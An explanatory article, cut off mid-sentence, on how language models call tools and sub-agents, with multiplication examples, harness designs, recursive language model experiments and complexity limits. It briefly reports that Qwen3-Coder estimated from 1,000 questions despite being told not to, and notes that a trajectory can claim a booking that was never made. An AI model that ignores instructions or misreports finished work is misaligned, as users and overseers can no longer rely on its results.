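# Language models that call tools and sub-agents: how delegation works, why it is hard to train, and what it changes

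## What a plain language model does and what a tool call adds

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding assistants and research agents all run on these networks. In most of these products, the network sits inside an ordinary program that scans its output for requests, known as tool calls, such as a line of code to run or a phrase to search for. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the text that the network reads next. Some tool calls start another run of a language model, which works on one part of the task and returns its answer as text. Users see a single stream of words, so they can easily lose track of which abilities come from the network and which come from the program.

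### Predicting the next token

A plain language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the tokens x₁ … xₜ, the network computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

A sampler then picks one token, either at random in proportion to these probabilities or by taking the most likely one. The program appends that token to the text, and the network runs again on the result. This repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end. Nothing in the loop looks anything up or executes anything.

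Two limits of this loop matter for delegation: the computation behind each token, and the length of text the network can read.

The network is a stack of layers, and each new token takes one pass through the stack. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested on arithmetic, has 94 layers. It applies those 94 layers in sequence whether the next token is an obvious comma or the sixth digit of a product. A longer text gives each layer more to read, so the raw count of operations does grow, but the number of steps that can follow one another stays the same. To get more steps in sequence, the model has to write more tokens. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical analysis of when written reasoning helps, treats a model that answers at once as a one-pass pipeline and charges a written chain of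 reasoning one pass per token. (Theorists have turned this into formal limits on what the network can compute.)

The context window is the limited stretch of text that the network can read when it produces the next token. Input and output share this space, as Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The network keeps no memory of a conversation between calls. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial, demonstrates this with a very small chatbot. The user mentions a blue shirt, then asks what colour the shirt is, and the model replies that it cannot see what the user is wearing, because the program sent only the second message. Once the program resends the whole conversation with each new message, the model answers correctly. A chatbot's memory of a conversation is therefore a transcript that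 some program keeps and resends, and the transcript has to fit in the window.

The weights, the billions of numbers that determine the network's predictions, come mainly from pretraining. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. The loss is about 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01, and near zero when p is close to 1. Backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the average loss L. Gradient descent then shifts all the weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step, and the process repeats with the next batch of text. Nobody needs to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that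 comes next. Later stages of training turn the network into an assistant, but it still takes in tokens and outputs probabilities.

### A six-digit product from the weights alone

Take 123,456 × 789,012, which equals 97,408,265,472. If the model has to answer without any working, the digits must come straight after the equals sign, with the leading digit first. The text might end up like this:

`123456 × 789012 = 97612845472`

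That wrong answer is made up, but the error is realistic. The size is about right and the first two and last four digits are correct, but the middle digits are wrong. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers missed the true product by only 1.1% on average. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers and tracked the loss on each digit of the product. The networks quickly learned the last two digits and the first one, but never learned the middle four.

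The middle digits are hard because most of the multiplication meets there. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. Column k of the product then collects every pair of digits whose positions add up to k:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k

The digit to write is (sₖ + carry) mod 10, and the rest carries over to the next column on the left. For the hundred-thousands digit in the example, k = 5, and the six digit products are 42, 40, 36, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 122. Adding the carry of 10 from the right makes 132, so the digit is 2 and the new carry is 13. The carry of 10 depends on fifteen other digit products in the lower columns. The network has to work all of this out before it writes the digit, and in the usual writing order it has not yet written any of the lower digits.

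Training is part of the problem. With ordinary training, the two-layer network that Bai and colleagues studied multiplied four-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, and a twelve-layer version did no better. A network of the same two-layer design reached 100% when its training data at first included the written working and then gradually left it out. So a network this small can carry out the method, at least for four-digit numbers, but next-token training on questions and answers alone did not produce it.

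Large models do much better. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 of them without allowing written working. Most solved over 90% of three-digit products. Scores on four-digit products ranged from 31.5% to 99.3%, and the models could not do five-digit products. The newest model tested was GPT-5.5, a generation behind GPT-6 Astra, which is in OpenAI's current documentation, so newer models may do better.

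Writing out the working helps, because each partial result gets its own passes through the network and then stays in the context, where later passes can read it:

`86,419,200,000 + 9,876,480,000 + 1,111,104,000 + 1,481,472`

These are the products of 123,456 with 700,000, 80,000, 9,000 and 12. The model still has to add them, and it can get the sum wrong too if it has to do it in one step. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a very small model's working on 983 × 43. The model gets all six partial products right but gives the total as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format had no place for running subtotals.

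Strong models can now work through such a calculation to the end. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) is an informal test that includes this product. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their answers right, on multiplications of up to nine digits by nine digits. Some models in the original 2025 run split the problem into easier pieces, so the test measures more than what a model can compute in a single pass. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that the models of that year used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens to work through one calculation.

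### The same product through a calculator

A calculator call replaces the working with a few dozen tokens. It starts before the user has asked anything, when the program around the model writes a description of each available tool into the context:

```
{"name": "calculator",
 "description": "Evaluates an arithmetic expression exactly.",
 "parameters": {"expression": "string"}}
```

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, tool descriptions go into the system message, which contains the instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. The descriptions use a syntax that the model was trained on, and they take up context like any other text. The guide suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

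The user's question follows, and the network predicts tokens exactly as before. Its training has made a request likely at a point like this, so what comes out is something like:

```
{"name": "calculator",
 "arguments": {"expression": "123456 * 789012"}}
```

No multiplication has happened yet. This is a string, and if nobody acted on it, it would stay one.

After the model writes a tool request, generation has to stop, because otherwise the model could go on to predict a plausible-looking result. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, which covers an older format for its Claude models, told developers to register the request's closing tag as a stop sequence, a string that ends sampling as soon as it appears. In the current interface, the program receives the reply with a label that gives a tool call as the reason for stopping.

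The program parses the request, finds the function named "calculator", passes it the expression and appends what the function returns:

```
{"result": "97408265472"}
```

It then sends the whole text back to the network: description, question, request and result. Generation resumes, and the network writes:

`123,456 × 789,012 = 97,408,265,472`

With the digits already in the context, the network only had to copy them and add the commas. This last reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends. On a larger task, the loop may repeat many times. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window. Codex therefore replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version once its length passes a threshold.

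At every stage, the network only wrote text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The code may run on the developer's machine or on Anthropic's servers, but the network's part is the same in both cases. The network also has no access to what happens inside the tool. In the tutorial from Educated Guesswork, a tool for reading the room temperature had no thermometer and always returned 25, and the model's reply to the user gave the temperature as 25°C.

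With a calculator, the network still has to produce a request at the right moment and copy twelve digits into it correctly. If it drops a digit, the calculator will return the correct answer to a different problem.

### Malformed requests and failed tools

Errors normally reach the model as text too. If a weather service is down, the program appends the error message where the temperature would have gone, and the model can tell the user. If a request lacks a required piece, such as the location, the program can append a message saying so. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude usually tries two or three more times with corrections, then apologizes. The program can only return errors this way if someone has written the code for it. The tutorial's program throws an error when the model names a tool that does not exist, instead of returning a message to the model.

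OpenAI's strict mode makes requests conform to the declared format. This prevents missing or extra fields, but a correctly formatted request can still have the wrong content. Educated Guesswork tested a small model, Mistral Small, with a request for the current temperature that didn't name a room. On some runs it returned a question about which room the user meant, but on others it filled in "living room" and the call went through without an error.

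A tool can also succeed and still confuse the model. When the tutorial's function for turning on the heating returned an empty string, the model told the user that it had no access to heating controls, although it had just used them. The author fixed this by having the function return a sentence saying that the heat was on.

### Harness, sub-agent, orchestrator, trajectory

The program that does this parsing, executing and appending is called the harness. Many developers also call it a scaffold, and usage is not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) was written after an employee asked people at a machine-learning conference about the terms and got conflicting explanations. It uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that runs the model. It also notes a broader sense,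 common among coding products, in which the harness is everything except the model.

A sub-agent is a separate run of a language model, with its own context, that another run starts to do part of a task. The caller can use it like any other tool, by sending it text and getting text back. But unlike a calculator, which is a fixed function, a sub-agent can call tools itself and start further sub-agents. The orchestrator is the model run that divides the task, starts the sub-agents and combines their answers, though some frameworks use the word for a separate controller above the agents.

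A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results. "Rollout", "trace" and "transcript" mean roughly the same thing. The record can differ from what happened, and Anthropic distinguishes between the two when it evaluates agents. A trajectory may end with the model saying that a flight is booked, but the attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

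### From WebGPT to late 2026

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions by issuing text commands to search, follow links and quote passages in a simple web browser. *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao, Yu and colleagues, got similar behaviour largely through prompting, with a few worked examples that alternated written reasoning with actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page. *Toolformer* (2023), by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu, Dessì and colleagues at Meta, trained a model to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools at suitable points in a text, using examples the model had largely generated itself. By 2025 OpenAI was training its o3 and o4-mini models to use tools during their reasoning, as the *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes.

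In late 2026, tool calling is a standard feature of the leading models. OpenAI's guide demonstrates it with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, which covers only the basics, includes it alongside sending a message and streaming a reply. Small open models that run on a personal computer can also call tools, but less dependably. Because the training is mostly general, developers can add a new tool just by describing it, but familiarity with a particular tool still helps. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use its own published tool formats for a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a developer's own equivalents.

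## Delegating to code, to sub-agents and to the model itself

A calculator handles one kind of problem. Many agents also have a tool that runs any program the model writes, and another that starts a sub-agent. Some harnesses connect the two by letting the program call a model while it runs.

A task from OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about long texts, can show how these differ. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses the benchmark in its experiments. The input is a file of 3,182 general-knowledge questions, such as "What is a tonne?" Each is on its own line, with a date and a user number. The answer to each question falls into one of six categories, such as a number, a place or a description, but the file does not label the questions by category. The task is to find out whether more of the answers are descriptions than numbers.

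### Running code

A code tool takes a program as its argument and returns whatever the program prints. The multiplication from the previous section becomes `print(123456 * 789012)`, and the same tool can sort a table, search a folder or fit a curve.

Often the program runs in a REPL (read-eval-print loop), an interactive session that runs one piece of code, shows the output and keeps the variables for the next piece. Jupyter notebooks work this way. The variables sit in the computer's memory and take up no room in the context window. For the trivia file, the model might start with:

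```
lines = open("questions.txt").read().splitlines()
print(len(lines))
print(lines[:3])
```

The variable `lines` now holds the whole file, but the context has grown only by the code, one number and three sample lines. The model can then write code that picks out questions by date or counts how many each user asked.

Ordinary code cannot easily identify questions whose answer is a number. A search for "how many" would miss "What is the current unemployment rate in the U.S.?" Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models*, call this kind of step a "fuzzy" sub-problem. They also point out that a model writing a program has to plan for every possible outcome in advance and makes coding mistakes. A REPL helps with both of these weaknesses, because the model can look at each result or error message before it writes the next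 line, but fuzzy sub-problems need a different solution.

### Starting a sub-agent

Sorting questions by meaning is easy for a language model, so the orchestrator can give that step to a sub-agent. The sub-agent starts in a fresh context with a task description from the orchestrator, takes as many turns as it needs, and sends back only its final answer. If it reads forty files and replies with one paragraph, the orchestrator's context grows by that one paragraph.

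Isolation saves space and can also improve accuracy. Models tend to do worse as their context gets longer, even when everything fits in the window, an effect known as context rot. Zhang and colleagues measured it in GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, on inputs from about 8,000 to about a million tokens. GPT-5 kept scoring well on longer inputs when it had to find one phrase hidden in unrelated text. On OOLONG, where the answer depends on nearly every line, its scores fell at much shorter lengths. A sub-agent that reads only a hundred questions has a context well below those lengths.

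The orchestrator has to decide what the sub-agent should know, because too much context distracts it and too little may leave out a fact it needs. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu et al., 2026) defines a sub-agent by its instruction, the context the orchestrator selects, its tools and its underlying model. The sub-agent works from the instruction and the selected context alone. It typically returns a short summary, any files it produced and, if it failed, the error messages.

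In AORCHESTRA, the orchestrator can only delegate or finish, and never works on the task directly. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, the system solved 80% of the tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires several steps and tools. OpenHands, the best of the other agents tested there, solved 66%. But with DeepSeek-V3.2, AORCHESTRA solved 76% of the software repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, while the simpler Mini-SWE agent solved 84%.

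For the trivia file, an orchestrator could make 32 batches of up to 100 questions and start a sub-agent for each, but it would have to write 32 requests and read 32 replies. With a file a hundred times longer, the requests and replies could fill the orchestrator's context window, which the sub-agents were supposed to keep free. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also points out that model providers limit how many tool calls a model can make in one turn.

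### A fresh context or a copy of the parent's

A sub-agent can also start with everything its parent has read. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a regular sub-agent gets neither the parent's conversation nor its variables, while a fork gets the parent's full context, according to *How Subagents Work*, an unofficial guide.

A fork suits a subtask that depends on a long discussion, because the parent doesn't have to restate the discussion and risk leaving something out. But the copied text takes up part of the child's context window, and the child inherits the parent's mistakes. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends that users who want an unbiased analysis ask for a sub-agent that has not seen the conversation. A reviewer whose context contains forty messages in favour of a design will probably find fewer problems with it.

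### Hierarchies and flat teams

Sub-agents normally form a hierarchy. Each one reports to the parent run that started it and has no contact with its siblings. This keeps one sub-agent's errors out of the others' contexts and makes the results easy to combine. But if one sub-agent finds something that another needs, the parent has to pass it on, and the parent may only see it once the work is done.

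In a flat team, the agents are peers that send each other messages. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes one version. Each agent has a mailbox, a file that the others can write to, and most teams share a task list. An agent that finishes a task takes the next free one. The program locks the list while an agent claims a task so that two agents cannot take the same one. It also holds back any task that depends on unfinished work.

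One session still leads the team, creates the tasks and combines the findings. The feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic suggests it for work where agents gain from challenging each other, such as testing rival explanations for a bug. For sequential work, or several edits to the same file, it recommends a single session or ordinary sub-agents. Teams use more tokens, and the number of possible conversations grows quickly with team size. Ten peers, for example, form 45 pairs. Researchers have compared teams of different sizes, with mixed results. The two designs are also becoming harder to distinguish, because Claude Code's sub-agents can now message each other if Claude named them when it started them.

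### Calling the model from inside a program

With either design, a model still has to write out every request. It can avoid this if its code can call a model. The harness adds one function to the REPL, here `llm_query`, which sends a string to a model and returns the reply as another string. The trivia task then takes a few lines:

```
labels = []
for i in range(0, len(questions), 100):
    batch = "\n".join(questions[i:i+100])
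    reply = llm_query("Give one category per question:\n" + batch)
    labels += reply.splitlines()
print(Counter(labels))
```

The loop makes 32 calls. Their replies go into the variable `labels`, and the model that wrote the code sees only the final tally. For a file a hundred times longer, it could write exactly the same code. (A careful program would also check that each reply contains as many labels as there were questions.)

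In 2024, Liu and colleagues built an early version of this called REPL-Plan. If the model's code calls a function that does not exist, the harness starts a child REPL with that function's name, and a model works out the answer there. The child shares no variables with its parent, receives only the call's arguments and returns only an answer. In one test, agents using the small model GPT-4o-mini had to add every product that matched a description to the cart on real shopping sites. REPL-Plan reached 39.6% of an expert's score, and a ReAct agent 17.6%. The two tied on simpler tasks that needed only one matching product, such as any one laptop.

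Commercial products now work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts that Claude writes and a separate program runs in the background. One function in the script starts a sub-agent, and another starts one for every item in a list. With ordinary sub-agents, Claude decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result goes into its context. In a workflow, the script determines what starts next and stores intermediate results in variables. Anthropic says ordinary sub-agents handle a few delegated tasks per turn, while a workflow can use dozens to hundreds of agents per run. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* warns that workflows use considerably more tokens than a typical session.

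### The recursive language model, line by line

The recursive language model of Zhang and colleagues goes a step further and keeps the user's own prompt out of the context. Reduced to its essentials, the algorithm looks like this:

```
1  env = start_repl(prompt=P)
2  env.add_function(sub_rlm)
3  history = [describe(env)]
4  while True:
5      code = model(history)
6      printed = env.run(code)
7      history += [code, describe(printed)]
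8      if "Final" in env:
9          return env["Final"]
```

In line 1, the harness starts a REPL and stores the user's whole prompt P in a variable. For the trivia task, P contains the question and the 3,182 lines. The harness has not yet passed any of it to the network.

In line 2, the harness adds a function that runs a model on any string. Code in the REPL can call this function any number of times.

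Line 3 starts the history, which is the text that the network will read. The history begins with a short description of the REPL, which gives the length of P, its first few characters and instructions for reading parts of it. This description stays about the same size whether P has ten thousand characters or ten million.

In lines 4 and 5, the main model run, called the root, reads the history and writes code. In its first turn, it typically prints a small part of P to see the format.

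*Line 6.* The REPL runs the code and keeps any new variables. Any sub-calls in the code happen here, and their replies stay in the REPL unless the code prints them.

In line 7, the harness adds the code to the history, along with the length of the printed output and a short excerpt from its beginning. The root therefore gets back only a fragment, even if it prints the whole file by mistake.

Once the code has set a variable called `Final`, the harness returns its value to the user (lines 8 and 9). The network doesn't have to write out the answer token by token.

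The history grows by a limited amount each turn, so the length of P no longer determines how much work the system can do. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds at most c, the root has about K/c turns. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per turn, that would be 136 turns, each of which can start any number of sub-calls.

The whole system takes in a string and returns a string, as a plain language model does. That makes recursion possible, since `sub_rlm` can run the same nine lines again on a piece of the prompt, with a new REPL and an empty history. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such calls as a stack of frames, in which the model reads only the frame it is working on and passes only the answer back to the frame below. (Theorists have also studied what this adds to the power of a fixed network.)

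In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the root model had to find the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The prompt included 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about thirty times what fits in GPT-5's window. The model first searched the documents for words such as "festival" and the names of likely dishes. It passed one promising result to a sub-call, which found the name, and two more sub-calls confirmed it. The run cost about eight cents.

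### Three differences from an ordinary scaffold

Zhang and colleagues compare their algorithm with a scaffold that looks very similar, because it also has a model in a loop, a code tool and a way to call another model. They point out three differences.

The ordinary scaffold puts the prompt into the model's context, so the prompt cannot be longer than the context window. When the context fills up, the scaffold has to summarize it and may lose details that matter later. The recursive model has what the paper calls a symbolic handle on the prompt, a variable name that its code can use to search, split or pass on the text. Without a handle, a model has to copy a passage into its code to process it there.

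In the ordinary scaffold, the model writes the answer itself, so the answer cannot exceed its output limit. The recursive model can build an answer in a variable over many steps and return the variable. This matters for tasks that ask for long lists. In one run, the task was to list every pair among the 131 users who met a condition, and a short loop produced the list of 8,515 pairs.

The ordinary scaffold also doesn't let code call a model. The main model can run a program or make a sub-call, but it has to write out each subtask itself. In the recursive model, code can make the sub-calls, so their number can grow with the length of the prompt or with its square. For example, a file of 787 questions has 309,291 pairs of questions, and a nested loop could send each pair to a model. That would be expensive. In the run with the 131 users, the model instead had sub-calls label each question once,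 then formed the pairs in ordinary code.

### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four tasks:

- **CodeQA** asks multiple-choice questions about software repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.
- **BrowseComp-Plus** has 150 questions, each with 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens). The answer depends on several of them.
- **OOLONG** has 50 tasks like the trivia example, with 131,000 tokens each.
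- **OOLONG-Pairs**, which the researchers made themselves, has 20 tasks with 32,000 tokens each. Each asks for every pair of users that meets some condition. The score is F1, which is high only if the list contains most of the correct pairs and few wrong ones.

One set of tests used GPT-5 as the root model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls, so strictly speaking the model was calling a smaller model from the same family rather than itself. The same tests were also run with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model.

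The simplest baseline was the model alone. Another baseline, a compaction agent, read the input in pieces and summarized whenever its context filled up. CodeAct wrote and ran code but had the prompt in its context. It also had either a keyword search or a function for sub-calls. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had the prompt either in its context or in a file.

Recursion depth is the number of levels of calls allowed. At depth 0, the root has the REPL but cannot call a model. At depth 1, its sub-calls are plain model calls. At depth 2 and above, a sub-call can be a complete recursive language model with a REPL of its own. These are the scores with GPT-5, and in brackets the average cost per task where the paper gives one:

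| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| CodeAct with search | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
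| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit in its context window. On OOLONG-Pairs, whose inputs fit easily, GPT-5 scored 0.1 alone, 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3, for about twice the cost.

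Costs varied widely between runs. The median run of the recursive model cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which it struggled to find an answer raised the average. Runs could also be very slow, because the implementation made sub-calls one after another. Across the three tasks tested at different input lengths, the recursive model was consistently better than GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens.

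### How much the self-calls add

The depth 0 results help show how much of the gain comes from keeping the prompt in a variable and how much comes from calling models from code. On BrowseComp-Plus, the score rises from 0 to 88.0 with the variable alone, and adding sub-calls at depth 1 raises it by only 3.3 points. On CodeQA, it similarly rises from 24.0 to 58.0 at depth 0, then to 62.0 at depth 1. In both tasks the answer is in a few places, which the model can usually find once it can search the input.

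On OOLONG, GPT-5 alone scored 44.0. Adding the variable without sub-calls (depth 0) lowered the score to 36.0. The root then had to sort the questions by keywords, whereas GPT-5 alone could read them all. Allowing sub-calls (depth 1), which could read the questions in small portions, raised the score to 56.0.

OOLONG-Pairs gained from both. Depth 0 scored 43.9, and each further level added between 7 and 15 points. But depth 0 gives the model a stored prompt, a REPL and a way to return long answers all at once. CodeAct, which could run code but kept the prompt in its context, scored 24.7. OpenCode, which could run code and had the prompt in a file, scored only 4.8. So a stored prompt and a code tool were not enough to reach 43.9. The difference may come from the option of returning a variable or from the instructions that Zhang and colleagues wrote for their system, but they did not test these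 separately.

OpenCode did better on other tasks. With the prompt in a file, it had the highest score on BrowseComp-Plus, 94.0, and beat the depth 1 system by two points on CodeQA. An agent that can search files already has most of what these tasks require. Moving the prompt to a file also raised Claude Code's score on BrowseComp-Plus, from 0 to 84.0. Claude Code scored only 6.5 on OOLONG-Pairs, but it ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.1, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

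Self-calls can also help when the input is short but the reasoning is long. LongCoT-mini is a set of problems with many interdependent steps. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them, and 50.6% as a recursive language model. Chess rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. The total rose to 65.6%, and mathematics recovered to 32.0%, when the model was also given detailed advice to break each problem into parts, have sub-calls solve them and check every answer before using it. Similar advice without the REPL lowered GPT-5.2's score to 28.6%.

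### How deep to go

For GPT-5, greater depth clearly helped only on OOLONG-Pairs, and that gain was measured on just 20 tasks. On OOLONG, depth 1 and depth 3 differed by two points, which is one task out of 50. On CodeQA, depth 3 was worse than depth 2.

Qwen3-Coder often did worse at greater depth. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, and its best CodeQA score, 66.0, came at depth 0. But its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.7 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder made many more of them than GPT-5, and at greater depth the sub-calls also write code, so a run can fail in more places.

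Qwen3-Coder also made far more sub-calls than GPT-5, which needed about ten for this kind of task. On the trivia file, Qwen3-Coder first wrote a function that would have called a model once per line. It ended up labelling only the first 1,000 questions, although it had been told not to estimate, and happened to get the right answer. The researchers had to add a warning to its instructions to stop it from making thousands of sub-calls.

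In the run with the 131 users, Qwen3-Coder had the list of pairs ready in a variable after its first step. It tried to return the variable, but the harness did not accept the attempt. It then checked the result several times, rebuilt it from scratch five times, and wrote out a wrong answer directly. The implementation lets the root either return a variable or write the answer directly, and models sometimes confuse the two. In some runs, the model returned a plan as the final answer.

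*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Depth 2 was never better than depth 1. In the hidden-phrase task, both models scored 100% alone, but DeepSeek dropped to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. Its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one depth 2 run, when asked to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text, it answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it must have learned in training.

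On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone and 60.0% at depth 1. The inputs had at most 65,536 tokens, half the length in the original experiment, so a strong model had less to gain from splitting them up. DeepSeek's score rose from 0% to 42.1%, but it is unclear how much the recursion helped. Wang found that DeepSeek had worked out answers without recursion and lost every point because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Each score comes from one run of 20 questions, which is too few for small differences to mean much. Still, the drop on the simple search task is large, and it fits the finding that the system helps little where the model alone already does well.

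### Giving the sub-calls tools

At depth 1, a sub-call can only read its text and reply. Lumer and colleagues replaced these calls with full agents, which can search files, run code, look things up on the web and start further agents. The parent starts the agents with ordinary tool calls for up to five items, and for more it writes a script that starts them all in parallel. The agents cannot see each other's work, and the tree of agents is limited to three levels by default.

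Lumer and colleagues tested this on 199 OOLONG tasks with up to 4 million tokens, using GPT-5 as the model, and their system scored 81.4%. Other researchers had measured 71.8% for a Codex coding agent on the same tasks, 64.4% for the recursive language model and 59.2% for GPT-5 with the whole text in its context. Lumer's team credits the harness for the gain, since the model was the same. That seems right, but their parent agent could also give each item its own sub-agent, so the test does not separate the effect of the tools from that of dividing the work more finely. They did not measure the cost.

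*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) takes some control away from the model. The model calls ready-made operations that the harness carries out, such as one that applies a request to many items in parallel, instead of writing its own loops. This rules out some programs that the model could otherwise write, but it guarantees that the process ends. With Claude Opus 4.6, the LCM coding agent scored higher than Claude Code on OOLONG at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens.

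### An 8B model trained to act as the root

The models in the main experiment had no special training for recursion, only a long set of instructions with worked examples. Small models had trouble following these, mainly because they were not good enough at writing code, so Zhang and colleagues trained one, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

They had the much larger Qwen3-Coder attempt 750 tasks from LongBench Pro, a benchmark unrelated to the four in the experiment. Qwen3-Coder ran as a recursive language model, with Qwen3-8B answering its sub-calls, and produced 2,250 trajectories. They threw out those that scored zero or ended after a single turn, which left 1,072. They then made each turn of the root a separate training example, with the history so far as the input and the code Qwen3-Coder wrote next as the output, and dropped turns that were too long for the small model.

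In 16% of the remaining turns, Qwen3-Coder had misused the command for writing out an answer directly, and in 13% it had misused the command for returning a variable. The researchers corrected these mistakes with a program, and the trained model did much better as a result.

The training covered only the root's role, teaching the model how to use the REPL and when a sub-call is worth making. The model could already handle the sub-calls themselves, which are ordinary requests to read something and answer a question. This narrow scope kept the training to the equivalent of 48 hours on one H100 chip.

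The new model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, beat the original Qwen3-8B in the same scaffold on all four tasks, by a median of 28%. It also ran more than three times as fast, because it made fewer mistakes. On three of the tasks it came close to GPT-5 working alone, though GPT-5 scored almost nothing on BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG-Pairs. RLM-Qwen3-8B was trained on unrelated tasks, so its gains suggest that it learned something general about working as a root. In a separate test, a 4-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens also improved on inputs of up to a million.

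## What delegation lets a fixed network compute

Theorists have worked out what a network with a fixed number of layers could compute with the best possible weights. They consider yes-or-no questions about an input of n tokens, such as whether a road map contains a route between two towns, and study how the resources needed to answer them grow with n. A complexity class is the set of all such questions that one kind of machine can answer within some limit on time, memory or size.

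### One pass, then written steps

A single pass most closely resembles a circuit of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the questions that a circuit can answer with a fixed number of layers, a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length n, and gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can answer only questions in TC⁰ in a single pass.

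The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and about log n bits for each number inside the network. They replace each part of a layer with a small circuit, so joining the circuits for a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. If each number has a fixed number of bits instead, the network can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can. These are the same circuits without majority gates, and they cannot compute whether most of their inputs are 1.

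In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) name tasks that a transformer cannot solve in a single pass for all input lengths, such as tracking a simple machine through a long series of state changes or deciding whether a route along one-way roads connects two points. These results assume that TC⁰ does not equal certain classes that contain it, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was still unknown in August 2026 whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input length.

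TC⁰ circuits can multiply, so multiplication is not one of the excluded tasks. When a model gets the middle digits of a product wrong, the cause is that network's size or training.

Written working adds power, and Merrill and Sabharwal bound the gain from both sides. If the network may write t tokens before its answer, then, leaving out logarithmic factors:

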